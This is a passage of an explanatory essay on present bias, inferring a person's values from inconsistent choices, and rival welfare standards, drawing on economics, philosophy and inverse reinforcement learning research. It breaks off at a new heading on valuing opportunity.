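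They tested this on simulated people with various biases, who moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. A program watched them, inferred their values and then acted on those values. Its score was the reward it obtained as a share of the maximum possible.

| What the program assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67 percent |
| People are rational apart from random errors | 80 percent |
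| People are close to rational, and the program learns their biases | 86 percent |
| The program knows some of their values, and learns their biases | 90 percent |

The program that learned biases and values together scored about 3 percent without the starting assumption that people are nearly rational. This would be expected from the impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because the neural network that learned the biases was also an imprecise planner. When simulated present-biased people made no random errors, an exact planner that wrongly treated them as unbiased scored about 96 percent, compared with about 91 percent for the better of the two learning methods. When the present-biased people also made random errors, the exact planner fell to 48 percent and the learning method reached almost 99 percent. Real people make random errors, which favours learning.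 But the program learned from thousands of examples, and no helper will have that many from one user.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

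*Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) argues that biases can help as well as hinder an observer who is trying to work out what someone wants. In one example, a person can reach one of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their choice doesn't show which they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one they value more. The walker's detour around the doughnut shop is informative in much the same way. In both cases, though, the observer has to know or guess the bias first.

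In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically doesn't generally contain enough information about their values to identify what would be best for them.

### Evidence a helper can gather

A helper who knows the user can check most directly by having them choose twice, once in advance and once when the choice takes effect, and repeating this over several weeks. If temporary circumstances or chance explain the changes, the user should sometimes work when they had planned to rest. If nearly all the changes favour whatever is pleasant now, present bias and poor foresight become more likely. The helper can also ask, while the user is watching the film, whether they plan to write the report next Friday. A user who no longer cares about the report won't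 plan to write it then either. Advance choices can't separate present bias from poor foresight, because both lead to the same reversals.

Comparing users' forecasts with their later behaviour shows whether they know what they will do. People may make casual forecasts just to be polite, so Heidhues and Strack point to contracts whose payouts depend on the user's later behaviour. Someone who keeps paying for a bonus they can collect only by finishing on Friday, and keeps failing to finish, has overestimated themselves. But they may have misjudged the work, as the student with the paper did, rather than their self-control. An accurate forecast doesn't rule out present bias either, since a sophisticated user correctly predicts their lapses.

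Demand for restraint is stronger evidence. If the quasi-hyperbolic model is right, a user who pays to lose an option, like Schelling's guest who wants no television in his room, must be time-inconsistent. Neither poor foresight nor patience that varies at random gives people a reason to do this. A lack of demand shows much less, because naive users see no need for restraint and even sophisticated users may not want the kind on offer. Heidhues and Strack prove that when each day's payoff comes independently from the same distribution, no quasi-hyperbolic user wants an earlier deadline, however biased they are. They would want one if they expected the job to get harder. Suppose a user with a β of one half must do a job that takes 0.9 units of effort today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after. Left alone, they will put it off until the last day, which from today feels like 0.75 units of effort.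 A deadline tomorrow would reduce that to 0.5.

The helper could also ask each day what the user would pay for someone else to take over the job immediately. As the days run out, the value of waiting for a good day drops more slowly for a present-biased user than for an unbiased one. In principle, the answers can therefore distinguish the two, but many are needed. In Heidhues and Strack's five-day example, even perfect answers were consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28. Twenty days of answers gave a precise estimate, but only if the analyst already knew that δ was 1.

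To test for poor foresight, the helper can give the user what they may be missing, such as a concrete description of what finishing the report would lead to, and a few quiet minutes to consider it. If the user then turns off the film, poor foresight is a good explanation. The film should stay available during those minutes. If the user had to wait for it, it would no longer be an immediate temptation, and present bias alone could explain the change.

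Asking the user for their reasons is the easiest method and often settles the matter. The helper can check factual reasons, such as whether the client really cancelled or whether the user has the wrong deadline. Reasons that concern the user's own values or rationality are less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, sometimes reverse their view of what is rational after hearing an argument, and are unaware of some of their own biases. "I've decided the report isn't worth it" may be a considered judgement or an excuse to keep watching a film. The helper can ask again on Monday, in different words and when no film is playing.

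## Choosing which of the user's choices to count

Even if the helper has ruled out a cancelled client, a bad night's sleep and a change of mind, leaving present bias as the only explanation, that doesn't show that the user would be better off writing. Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, but this user would choose to write if deciding a week ahead and chooses the film on the day. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, complained that economists had been too casual about which of these choices they counted.

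### The main standards

It helps to label the user's earlier and later selves by week. In the report example, the week-0 self is the user in the week before the first of the four Saturdays, when all the films are still to come. The week-1 self is the user on the first Saturday, and so on.

Under the long-run standard, which ignores β, the helper in the report example adds up enjoyment and effort regardless of when they come. Another standard goes by what the user would commit to at the outset if they could bind themselves. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, calls this the precommitment criterion. The two standards agree when everything at stake is still in the future, but they can differ when some of it is immediate. Rasmusen imagines someone who commits to climbing Everest without oxygen in a year's time so that he can boast about it at a party tonight. Suppose the boasting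 gives him 10 units of enjoyment and the climb takes 15 units of effort. If β is one half, he counts the climb as only 7.5 tonight, so he commits to it. By the long-run standard, he ends up 5 units worse off.

One could instead count what the user prefers at the moment of choosing, even if present bias affects that preference. On Friday, this would mean letting the user watch the film without intervening, unless they were wrong about what would happen next.

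Economists who don't want to take sides between a user's selves can use the Pareto criterion, which they normally apply to different people. Under this criterion, a change is an improvement if at least one self gains and none loses. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a similar criterion based on choices instead of selves. They count option x as better than option y if the user never chooses y when x is available, and call this unambiguous choice. The condition must hold at every date and for every way of presenting the options, except in situations that the analyst has excluded for a stated reason. They prove that this ranking can't be circular, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x. They also prove that any standard that ranks options more finely must sometimes overrule a choice that the analyst hasn't excluded.

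A helper could also weigh one self's gains against another's losses. In Rasmusen's example, a vice is worth $5,000 to a person now, but their future self would pay $20,000 to prevent it. Banning the vice is then an improvement on balance, but not a Pareto improvement unless the present self receives compensation.

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, also weigh the selves against each other, including how each self feels about the past. They object to giving the earliest self all the weight, which they call the "dictatorship of the present". They think people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have done an unpleasant job last week than do one this evening. If people never changed their ranking of whole lives, they would have to care more about events the longer ago they happened, so a thirty-year-old would care more about an apple eaten at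 the age of three than about one eaten today.

So even people without present bias can disagree with their later selves. Suppose the Friday report takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit a week later, and the user's β is 1 but their δ is one half per week. On Friday, writing is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to them, so they don't write, and they never planned to. A week later the benefit would be immediate, and if they discount the past by half as well, the effort would count for only 3. They would then wish they had written the report, since having done so would be worth 10 − 3 = 7. Caplin and Leahy describe procrastination as this wish that one had acted earlier, which can arise even if the person never broke a plan. A helper who adopts Caplin and Leahy's standard can therefore find fault with a user who did exactly as planned.

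Giving later selves even a small weight can matter. If a person discounts the future by 5 percent a year and their later selves ignore the past, giving each future year's self one twentieth of the present self's weight cancels the discounting completely.

### The report and the two payments

Suppose the helper can get the user to write the report in week 1. With β at one half, a naive user left alone would write it in week 4 and miss the film worth 13, while a sophisticated user would write it in week 2 and miss the film worth 5. The table shows what each self loses with and without help, assuming no self cares about the past.

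| Self | Naive user: week 1 instead of week 4 | Sophisticated user: week 1 instead of week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 1.5 instead of 6.5 | 1.5 instead of 2.5 |
| Week 1 | 3 instead of 6.5 | 3 instead of 2.5 |
| Week 2 | 0 instead of 6.5 | 0 instead of 5 |
| Week 3 | 0 instead of 6.5 | 0 either way |
| Week 4 | 0 instead of 13 | 0 either way |

Every self of the naive user gains, including the week-1 self, who would deny it at the time. That self thinks the burden of waiting will be 2.5, but it will be 6.5, because they won't write until week 4.

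The naive user ends up writing in week 4 although week 1 was available, so if that choice counts, week 1 isn't unambiguously better. It is unambiguously better if the helper excludes choices that rest on a false forecast, because a user who knew that the report would slip to week 4 would write it in week 1.

The sophisticated user is harder to judge, because the week-1 self loses half a unit from intervention and has made no mistake about what will happen. By the long-run standard, writing in week 1 is better, because the user loses 3 instead of 5. The Pareto criterion doesn't rank the two options, since the week-1 self loses if the helper intervenes and the week-0 and week-2 selves lose if the helper doesn't. Unambiguous choice gives no ranking either, because the user would pick week 1 in a binding choice made in week 0, but week 2 in one made in week 1. If the helper adds up gains and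 losses, intervention is better unless the week-1 self counts for more than twelve times as much as each of the others. But adding them up assumes that a unit means the same to every self, and no choice the user makes could confirm that.

Compensating the week-1 self could resolve this dispute. Suppose the helper also provides a treat worth 2 units in week 1, and the user gives up 2 units in week 2 in return. The week-1 self values this exchange at 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, which more than makes up for the half unit lost by writing. The week-2 self gives up 2 but avoids a loss of 5. The week-0 self still gains 1. Rasmusen shows that a ban on a vice, combined with a transfer of this kind, can benefit every self. His argument works only if the person can't borrow, since someone who could borrow freely would already have shifted as much enjoyment to the present as they wanted.

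The standards conflict in the same way over the choice between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, if the dollars are treated as units of pleasure. If a helper makes the user wait, the user gets the equivalent of 55 units instead of 100, judged by the user's preferences today. But on each of the previous thirty days, the user would have preferred to wait.

| Standard | Naive user: is week 1 better? | Sophisticated user: is week 1 better? | Is waiting for the 110 better? |
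|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest self | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self choosing now | Yes, given a correct forecast | No | No |
| Agreement among all selves | Yes | No ranking | No ranking |
| Unambiguous choice | Yes, excluding false forecasts | No ranking | No ranking |
| Gains and losses, with equal weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A helper can therefore often put off choosing a standard when the user is naive and procrastinating does them a lot of harm. But if the user understands what they are doing, whether to intervene depends on which standard the helper chooses.

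### The case for judging from a distance

Supporters of the long-run standard argue that people choose more calmly when no cost or reward is immediate. Rasmusen, who doesn't adopt the standard, thinks it would be right if present bias were a failure of control over immediate actions. If someone lit a cigarette without consciously intending to, nobody would treat the action as evidence of what was good for them.

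In their 2005 paper, Bernheim and Rangel add an argument based on duration. They describe a person who is normally in a "cold" state but occasionally enters a brief "hot" one, in which they want different things. As the hot states get shorter, the share of the person's life spent in the cold state approaches 100 percent. If each state is weighted by its duration, the cold preferences end up determining what is good for the person. The hot preferences still matter for predicting behaviour, since a lapse of a few seconds can have consequences that last for years.

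The same reasoning applies to β and δ. A user weighs next month's Tuesday against next month's Wednesday the same way every day until that Tuesday comes, when β gives Tuesday extra weight. Bernheim and Rangel report a proof that, if a person's horizon is long enough, a large class of methods for combining the selves gives results close to the long-run standard, because each self's influence shrinks towards zero as the number of selves grows.

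This is the best argument for the long-run standard, because it doesn't require anyone to declare the present self mistaken. It is less persuasive for the report, where the horizon is four weeks, and even over a long horizon it depends on how one counts. By 2008, Bernheim and Rangel themselves had doubts about majority rule. Counting dates favours the long-run standard, but counting how often people face each kind of choice might favour the short-run view, since people may make far more choices on the spot than in advance. Bernheim and Rangel also point out that a person's rare choices may be the better guide, as when someone usually misunderstands their options and sees them clearly only when a friend explains them.

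### The charge of favouring one viewpoint

Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) argue in *Behavioral Public Economics* that nothing in the β and δ formula makes β a bias. In their example, Norma plans in the morning to have salad for lunch but orders pizza at noon. One could say that she truly prefers salad and is weak at lunchtime, or equally that living in the moment makes her happy and she overthinks things when she plans ahead. Because both descriptions fit the formula and predict the same lunches, Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias".

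They suspect that economists favour the long-run standard because of their own habits, and call this "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their values on everyone else. As reasons for caution, they mention that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds seldom regret spending too little time at the office. These observations are weak evidence. Caplin and Leahy cite a study in which people looking back on their lives most regretted not spending more time on education, which suggests the opposite. A stronger reason for caution is that, if the only evidence is that Norma's plans and actions differ, calling her actions the mistake is an assumption.

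Asking Norma which of her choices she would like others to respect doesn't help, because she has to answer either before lunch, when she favours salad, or at lunch, when she favours pizza. Economists who ask people which of their choices should count usually ask in advance. Bernheim and Taubinsky object that this assumes the point in dispute, that the advance view is the unbiased one.

Other economists reject the idea that the user's preferences conflict. In a model by Gul and Pesendorfer, people care about which options they have as well as which one they take. A user may want the film out of the house because resisting it is unpleasant, and still approve of what they would do if it stayed. The helper then doesn't have to choose between selves. But if users care about the act of choosing, what they choose for themselves may be a poor guide to what a helper should choose for them. Bernheim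 and Taubinsky illustrate this with another story about Norma. Whenever she divides money with a friend, she splits it equally, because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. Secretly, she wishes that someone would take the decision out of her hands and give her all of it, but none of her own choices could reveal this wish.

### What it costs to leave options unranked

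A helper who counts every choice avoids taking sides but often learns little. With β at one half, a payment tomorrow is unambiguously better than 100 today only if it is more than 200, and unambiguously worse only if it is less than 100. Payments between those amounts can't be ranked. With β at 0.75, which is within the range that experiments have found for effort, the payments that can't be ranked run from 100 to about 133. Bernheim and Rangel themselves complained in 2005 that the Pareto criterion across selves often fails to rank the policies people care about and gives policymakers little clear guidance, and unambiguous choice often has the same defect.

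The gap can become very large when people make decisions in stages. In the coupon example, the sophisticated user chose the film worth 3 when the one worth 13 was available, so the film worth 13 isn't unambiguously better. Yet every self prefers it, even the week-1 self, who values it at 6.5 and the other film at 3.

Bernheim and Rangel work out what their standard requires when a sophisticated user chooses among rewards. The user's first self values the less attractive option in the usual way, applying β once to everything in the future. The other option is unambiguously better only if it is worth more than this even after β has reduced it again for every period of delay. In the coupon example, the film worth 13 is three weeks away, so it counts for 13 × (½)³, or about 1.6, which is less than 3. With a much milder β of 0.95 per day and no ordinary discounting, a reward thirty days away would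 have to be almost five times as large as an immediate one, and a reward a year away more than a hundred million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their standard may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

One proposal for narrowing the set of choices that count is to ignore decisions that people make in stages, on the grounds that these don't express a single coherent view, and to keep only choices that settle everything at once. This puts the film worth 13 above the film worth 3. When someone has to spread a sum of money over a lifetime, the only plan that survives is the one they prefer at the very first moment. If that first period is short, the result is close to the long-run standard. The proposal doesn't settle the sophisticated user's report, because the user could make a binding choice among all four Saturdays in either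 week 0 or week 1, and would choose differently in each.

But even a partial ranking can be useful. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norman, who has two football tickets. If he is never willing to sell them for less than 50 dollars and always willing to sell them for more than 60, using them is worth between 50 and 60 dollars to him. A helper could treat the report the same way. If the user would need at least 20 dollars to give up the film, even when they are most eager to watch it, an interruption that takes away 5 dollars' worth of enjoyment and saves them 50 dollars is an improvement by any of their choices.

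### Discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Taubinsky would discard a choice only if it meets two conditions. First, the person must choose differently in some other situation where the options or their presentation differ. Second, the discarded choice must rest on a misunderstanding, given the information the person had, of what the options are or what they lead to, and the conflicting choice must not. Both conditions are needed because two conflicting choices may each express a reasonable view, and people who misunderstand their options sometimes still choose the right one.

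Bernheim explains the idea with two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one contains pears, but Norma remembers the yellow one as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box. An observer can call her choice of box a mistake without criticising her taste in fruit. An observer who thinks she ought to like pears more than apples only disagrees with her. Bernheim and Rangel describe American visitors to London who make the same kind of mistake when they look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. They want to cross safely and would thank anyone who pulled them back.

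Temptation doesn't fit this pattern so easily. Bernheim and Taubinsky consider four things that could be wrong with a choice: the person may misunderstand which actions are available, misunderstand the results of those actions, fail to pick the action that best serves their goals, or have the wrong goals. They won't discard a choice because the goals are wrong. They argue that treating weakness of will as a failure to serve one's goals presupposes that the user's goals are the ones from Monday. If the user has different goals once the film starts, the helper is objecting to those goals.

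Bernheim and Taubinsky make an exception for addiction, because they think there is evidence that addicts misunderstand what they are choosing. Part of the brain learns which cues predict a reward. Addictive drugs disrupt this system, so that in places and situations the person associates with the drug, it greatly overestimates how rewarding the drug will be. Bernheim and Taubinsky would therefore disregard choices that addicts make around such cues. They don't extend this to ordinary temptation, where they find little general evidence of misunderstanding.

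A helper has to apply the test to the particular user. If the film has made the user forget the client's deadline, the choice to keep watching rests on a misunderstanding and doesn't count. If the user remembers the deadline, knows what missing it will cost and still prefers the film, the choice counts. Monday's plan has to pass the same test, and it fails if the user had forgotten how tedious the writing would be. When both choices count, the helper has no ranking of them. Many people will find this hard to accept if the user says during the film that they really ought to be writing. For Bernheim, such remarks can help to predict what a well-informed user would choose, but they don't override a choice that was already well informed.

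Clearing up a single misunderstanding can also do harm. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention savers who overestimate the benefits of compound interest but still save too little because of present bias, if present bias is a mistake. Teaching them the correct figures would make them save even less. Similarly, a user may write the report only because they overestimate how grateful the client will be.

The test resolves part of the naive user's case. In week 1 they put the report off because they wrongly expect to write it in week 2, and they would write it at once if they knew the alternative was week 4. That choice meets both conditions, so the helper can disregard it. But if the helper only corrects the forecast and the user believes the correction, the user becomes sophisticated, goes to the cinema in week 1 and writes in week 2. Every self prefers this to writing in week 4. If the helper still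 wants the report done in week 1, the user can now refuse without any misunderstanding, and the long-run standard again conflicts with the user's present choice.

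## Asking whether the user has one true preference

A helper who can't decide which of the user's choices to count might hope to find out what the user really wants. Suppose a user arranges on Sunday evening to run with a friend at seven the next morning. At seven it is dry, and the user is rested and free of pain, but they decide to stay in bed. By noon they regret it. The friend thinks the user truly wanted to run. If the friend is right, there must be some reason why the user's plan on Sunday and regret at noon are better evidence of what they want than their decision at seven.

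### Two selves and no referee

Schelling thinks that when someone's moods merely vary, it is as if a referee treated them all fairly. In the hard cases, he believes there is no referee. Two selves take turns being in command, and each has strong views about what should happen when the other takes over. They have no agreed way of weighing their wishes and can hardly negotiate, since they are never present together. Winston and Margolis think such people do have a referee, and Schelling isn't sure whether they disagree with him about the facts or only about how to model them.

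Schelling offers the explanation that a person who has just woken up isn't thinking properly and can't picture how they will feel at noon. But he also asks whether the self who sets the alarm fully appreciates how unpleasant it will be to get up. He answers yes, then adds, "But notice: I am not in bed." He writes only when he is awake, so nobody represents the self that would rather sleep. The friend at the door isn't impartial either, because they are already up and dressed and want company.

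This weakens the argument that the run must be better because everyone who thinks about it calmly agrees, though it doesn't show that staying in bed is better. Schelling suggests that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. The helper would then have to treat two conflicting claims fairly, as if they came from two people. Schelling doesn't think anyone can do this by measuring the gains and losses, and concludes that in practice he himself takes sides. Read (2006) later titled an article on the ethics of self-command *Which side are you on?*

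Schelling finds it easy to take sides when someone drowsy is freezing to death in the woods and refuses to move, but he is less sure about exercise. Some good intentions fail because the person was never very serious about them, and someone who committed to an exercise programme they couldn't quit might find it boring and regret it. The friend should therefore find out how much the run mattered to the user before siding with Sunday's plan.

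In a footnote, Schelling credits the philosopher Jon Elster with a way of choosing between the selves. Typically only one self plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, who thinks only about the present episode. Elster sees this as a reason to regard the planner as authentic. This reasoning would favour the run, since the user planned ahead on Sunday by inviting the friend but made no plans at seven.

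### When the rule-maker is too strong

Cowen (1991) argues in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation* that a person's impulsive side can plan too. He cites a study of radio appeals for American war bonds, in which some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. He also imagines an employee who agrees to be on call at weekends, which makes it harder to go on an alcohol-free camping trip. The impulsive side can also recruit friends, by showing them the person's rigid habits so that they urge the person to relax. Similarly, the runner might accept a late dinner invitation on Sunday to have an excuse to sleep in. If both sides make plans, planning doesn't show which of them is authentic.

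Cowen also denies that people are always better off following their own rules. His most extreme example is Immanuel Kant, whose servant had orders to wake him at five every morning and never let him sleep longer, however much he pleaded. Kant took his daily walk in all weathers and kept his mouth closed because he thought breathing through it was unhealthy. According to his biographer, Kant's anxious obedience to rules eventually mastered him and left no room for spontaneity. Cowen thinks many people have a milder form of this problem, including workaholics and compulsive exercisers.

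He explains this by comparing the two selves to people who harm others without bearing the consequences. Each may care too little about the other, so the rule-making self can impose too much discipline and the impulsive self too little. An occasional lapse may even help keep the rules in force. For example, a dieter might cheat now and then because they know that total abstinence would eventually make them abandon the diet.

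Cowen says he relies on argument and anecdote, and he accepts that people's rules may need to override their impulses when alcohol or hard drugs are involved. He doesn't show how common excessive discipline is. But one compulsive exerciser is enough to refute the claim that the earlier plan always expresses the true preference. If this runner never misses a morning, even when ill, asking a friend to let them stay in bed may be an improvement.

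### Bargaining from one morning to the next

In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) argues that willpower comes from bargaining among a person's successive motives. His explanation relies on the hyperbolic rule and does not assume an inner ruler or source of strength.

Suppose staying in bed is worth 6 units immediately, a run brings 10 units a day later, and the user weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d). The user values this morning's run at 5, so they stay in bed. The totals change if the user chooses one policy for several mornings in a row.

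| Mornings covered by the choice | Value of staying in bed | Value of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

When the choice covers four mornings, the user prefers to run, even though the payoffs on each morning haven't changed. Under the quasi-hyperbolic rule with β at one half and δ at 1, two mornings are enough, since running is then worth 10 and staying in bed 9. An exponential discounter wouldn't change their mind, because adding mornings doesn't change the ratio between the two totals. Ainslie cites an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students chose between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. They took the larger sum much more often when they had to choose for five weeks at once.

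Nothing forces the runner to make one decision for all four mornings. Ainslie's explanation for why they might is that people predict their own behaviour partly by watching what they do, so each morning's run is evidence of whether the plan will last. If the runner skips today's run, they become less confident that they will run tomorrow. Tomorrow's effort then seems less worthwhile, which makes another skipped run more likely.

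Ainslie illustrated this by asking a conference audience to imagine a game in which people take turns choosing whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects gets a euro, while a player who cooperates earns ten cents for everyone present. Cooperating therefore means giving up 90 cents, and the player comes out ahead only if it leads at least ten later players to cooperate instead of defecting. Later players have no reason to punish anyone, but they look at earlier choices to judge whether cooperation is likely to continue.

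Ainslie also imagines an angel telling a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today. Refusing a cigarette today would then seem pointless. If the angel instead told her that she would never smoke again after today, having the cigarette would seem harmless. Refusing it is worth the effort only if whether she will smoke in the future is still in doubt. This is a good argument that people treat their choices as precedents, though a thought experiment can't show how much of everyday self-control works this way. Ainslie concedes that testing this process directly by experiment is impractical.

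On Ainslie's account, the resolution to run every morning is part of a bargain, and no separate faculty of reason produces it. His standard of rationality is the person's longest-range interest, but he denies that strict rules always serve it. When a run matters more as a test of the resolution than for its own sake, the user may become rigid and less able to enjoy it. The friend therefore can't infer from the strength of the user's resolve that running is good for the user. But by skipping a run, the user may lose more than one day's exercise, because the lapse can become a precedent. This is less likely if the user regards the day as an exception, such as a holiday.

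*Team reasoning* is a more hopeful reply to Schelling. In this theory, members of a group can ask what the group should do as well as what each of them should do. The chapter *Team reasoning, framing, and self-control* (2013) applies the theory to a single person by treating the self as a team of short-lived agents. At seven o'clock the user could ask what they should do as a person who exists over time, and this may help them to get up. They wouldn't need a referee, because any of the selves could take this wider view. But the user may not think to ask the question while in bed, or may ask it and still conclude that they need a rest.

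### What the user endorses on reflection

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered what people want their own desires to be. At seven the user has some desire to run and a stronger one to stay in bed. If they also want the desire to run to be the one they act on, they fail by staying in bed. Frankfurt compared two addicts who both take the drug. The one who hates their craving and wishes they would not act on it takes the drug against their own will, while the one who is content to have the craving does not.

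Frankfurt's view helps the friend because the user can endorse a desire even while acting against it. A user who refuses to go for the run but calls down that they hate being like this endorses the desire to run. If they instead say happily that a warm bed is one of the pleasures of life, they endorse the desire to stay in bed. The user skips the run in both cases, but on Frankfurt's view their true preference is different.

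In his 1975 paper *Free Agency*, Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is only another desire. If the desire to run needs endorsement before it counts as the user's own, the endorsement seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit themselves so decisively that there is no point in asking further questions. He later compared this to checking a sum, which people stop doing once they are satisfied with the answer. This explains how someone could stop without being arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they stopped in the right place, since people can be satisfied with a wrong sum. Kant seems to have wholeheartedly endorsed getting up at five, but that doesn't show he was right to do it.

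Watson instead distinguished what people desire from what they value, meaning what they judge worth having or doing. A user could crave an extra hour in bed without thinking it worth much. This distinction avoids an endless series of desires about desires, but people's judgements about what is worthwhile can also depend on when they make them.

Someone who thinks about a choice well in advance is still in some particular state, and that state can affect the answer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, even when the delivery time was the same. The pull of an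 immediate reward can't explain the difference, because none of them could eat the snack for another week.

Reflection may also favour whatever sounds respectable. Ainslie warns that people in experiments tend to express the preferences they believe to be rational. A user has even more reason to do this when talking to a friend who is wearing running shoes. The friend would learn more by asking several times, including when the user is rested, tired, or still in bed. If the user endorses running nearly every time, the friend has good evidence that the goal is stable, whether or not the user has a true self.

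### What a better-informed user would want

Informed-desire theories ask what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. The philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. If he knew this, he would want his uninformed self to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one because the two may have different needs. For example, a person who knows the way doesn't need a map, but would want someone who is lost to have one.

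The theory gives a clear answer if the user has forgotten how good they feel after a run, or doesn't know that the extra hour in bed will leave them groggy. But a user who knows these things and can vividly imagine both options may still want to run when they think about it on Sunday and want to stay in bed at seven. More information can't settle this conflict, because it doesn't come from ignorance. A theorist who insists that the fully informed user would run must also be assuming something about which desires should count.

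People might also disagree with their later selves because they don't fully identify with them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological continuity and connectedness. *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* (Mitrouchev and Buonomo, 2023) lists the links he meant, including memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and similarity of character. Since many of these links weaken over the years, Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future. He didn't think this excused great imprudence, which he compared to harming another person.

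Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, found that people who felt less connected to their future selves were more willing to accept smaller rewards to get them sooner. The same happened when the experimenters lowered that feeling of connection. A helper might therefore be able to make a user more patient by strengthening the connection, but this would change how much the user cares about the future and wouldn't necessarily reveal a preference they had all along.

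Fading connections can't explain the missed run. If half of a person's links to their present self disappeared every ten years, they would lose about 0.02 percent in one day, far too little to make noon seem unimportant at seven. Parfit's view matters more if the user runs mainly to be healthy at seventy. A user who feels only loosely connected to that older person may have less reason to run, and need not be making a mistake by skipping it.

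Mitrouchev and Buonomo think that economists should establish what makes someone the same person over time before giving any self authority. They find every simple rule for choosing a self arbitrary. For example, a rule that favoured people's judgements between the ages of thirty and forty would ignore those who make better sense of their lives at twenty-four or sixty-seven. But the friend has no doubt that the person in bed is the same person who will complain at noon, and still doesn't know which wish to follow. We may need a theory of identity to explain why the user is responsible for both choices, but it seems unlikely to provide a way to rank them.

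### Correcting choices for error

Many behavioural economists hope to find a person's true preference by removing the effects of mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. An economist treats choices that conflict with reasonable assumptions about rationality as mistakes, then tries to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without the faulty reasoning. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

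The method works well when everyone agrees on what the person is trying to do. Infante and colleagues mention electricity customers who choose a needlessly expensive tariff because the price lists are complicated. The electricity is identical, so an observer can safely assume the customers would rather pay less. The method works less well in an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had just been given a mug wanted a median of 7.12 dollars to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only 3.12 dollars. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

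The runner's case is more like the mug than the electricity. The runner can be fully attentive, know all the facts and understand them perfectly, so calling their choice a mistake depends on the requirement of complete self-control. Bernheim and Taubinsky's objection about weakness of will applies to that requirement, because the requirement assumes that Sunday's goals are the runner's real ones.

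Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell of hunger, habit, shifting attention and everything else that makes people inconsistent. The inner agent is supposed to know what the person really wants, but the economists who rely on it offer no psychological account of how it works. A person's liking for a warm bed and their liking for the feeling after a run both come from ordinary psychology, so removing it all might leave no preferences to discover. Infante and colleagues also reject the idea that choices vary with context because people reason badly. They point out that a small child who wants chocolate isn't making a mistake, even if a parent is right to refuse it.

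The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their targets, supports purification as a way of measuring welfare, though he has serious reservations about using nudges as policy. His reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), denies that the method needs an inner agent, because an observer can ask what the whole person would prefer if a particular error were removed. People do this when they tell a friend that the shop has closed and assume that the friend no longer wants to walk there.

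Infante and colleagues maintained their objection in their reply. Hausman's question has a clear answer when the observer can identify the error independently, as with the closed shop. The runner's inconsistency doesn't reveal a particular error, so there may be no fact about what the runner would prefer without one. Hausman seems right that an observer can correct a mistake without assuming a hidden agent, though some inconsistencies seem to contain no mistake, as his critics argue.

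Lukas Beck defended purification in a different way in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023). He distinguishes rationality in how people reason from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If the user intends to run at seven, believes that this requires getting up now, and doesn't intend to get up, their attitudes don't fit together. An observer can recognise this without claiming that the user's psychology contains a perfect reasoner, because consistency is a standard the observer applies. But the user could restore consistency either by getting up or by giving up the plan. To recommend one, the friend needs a reason to think that one attitude matters more to the user than the other.

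Johanna Thoma, in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), argues that economists can do without hidden preferences. She thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion of unambiguous choice survives the criticism of the inner rational agent, because it leaves options unranked where a person's choices conflict. Since the runner's wishes on Sunday conflict with those at seven, the criterion would leave running and staying in bed unranked. But if the runner always prefers an evening run to no run at all, even at seven, the friend can suggest running in the evening without identifying a true self.

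### Valuing opportunity

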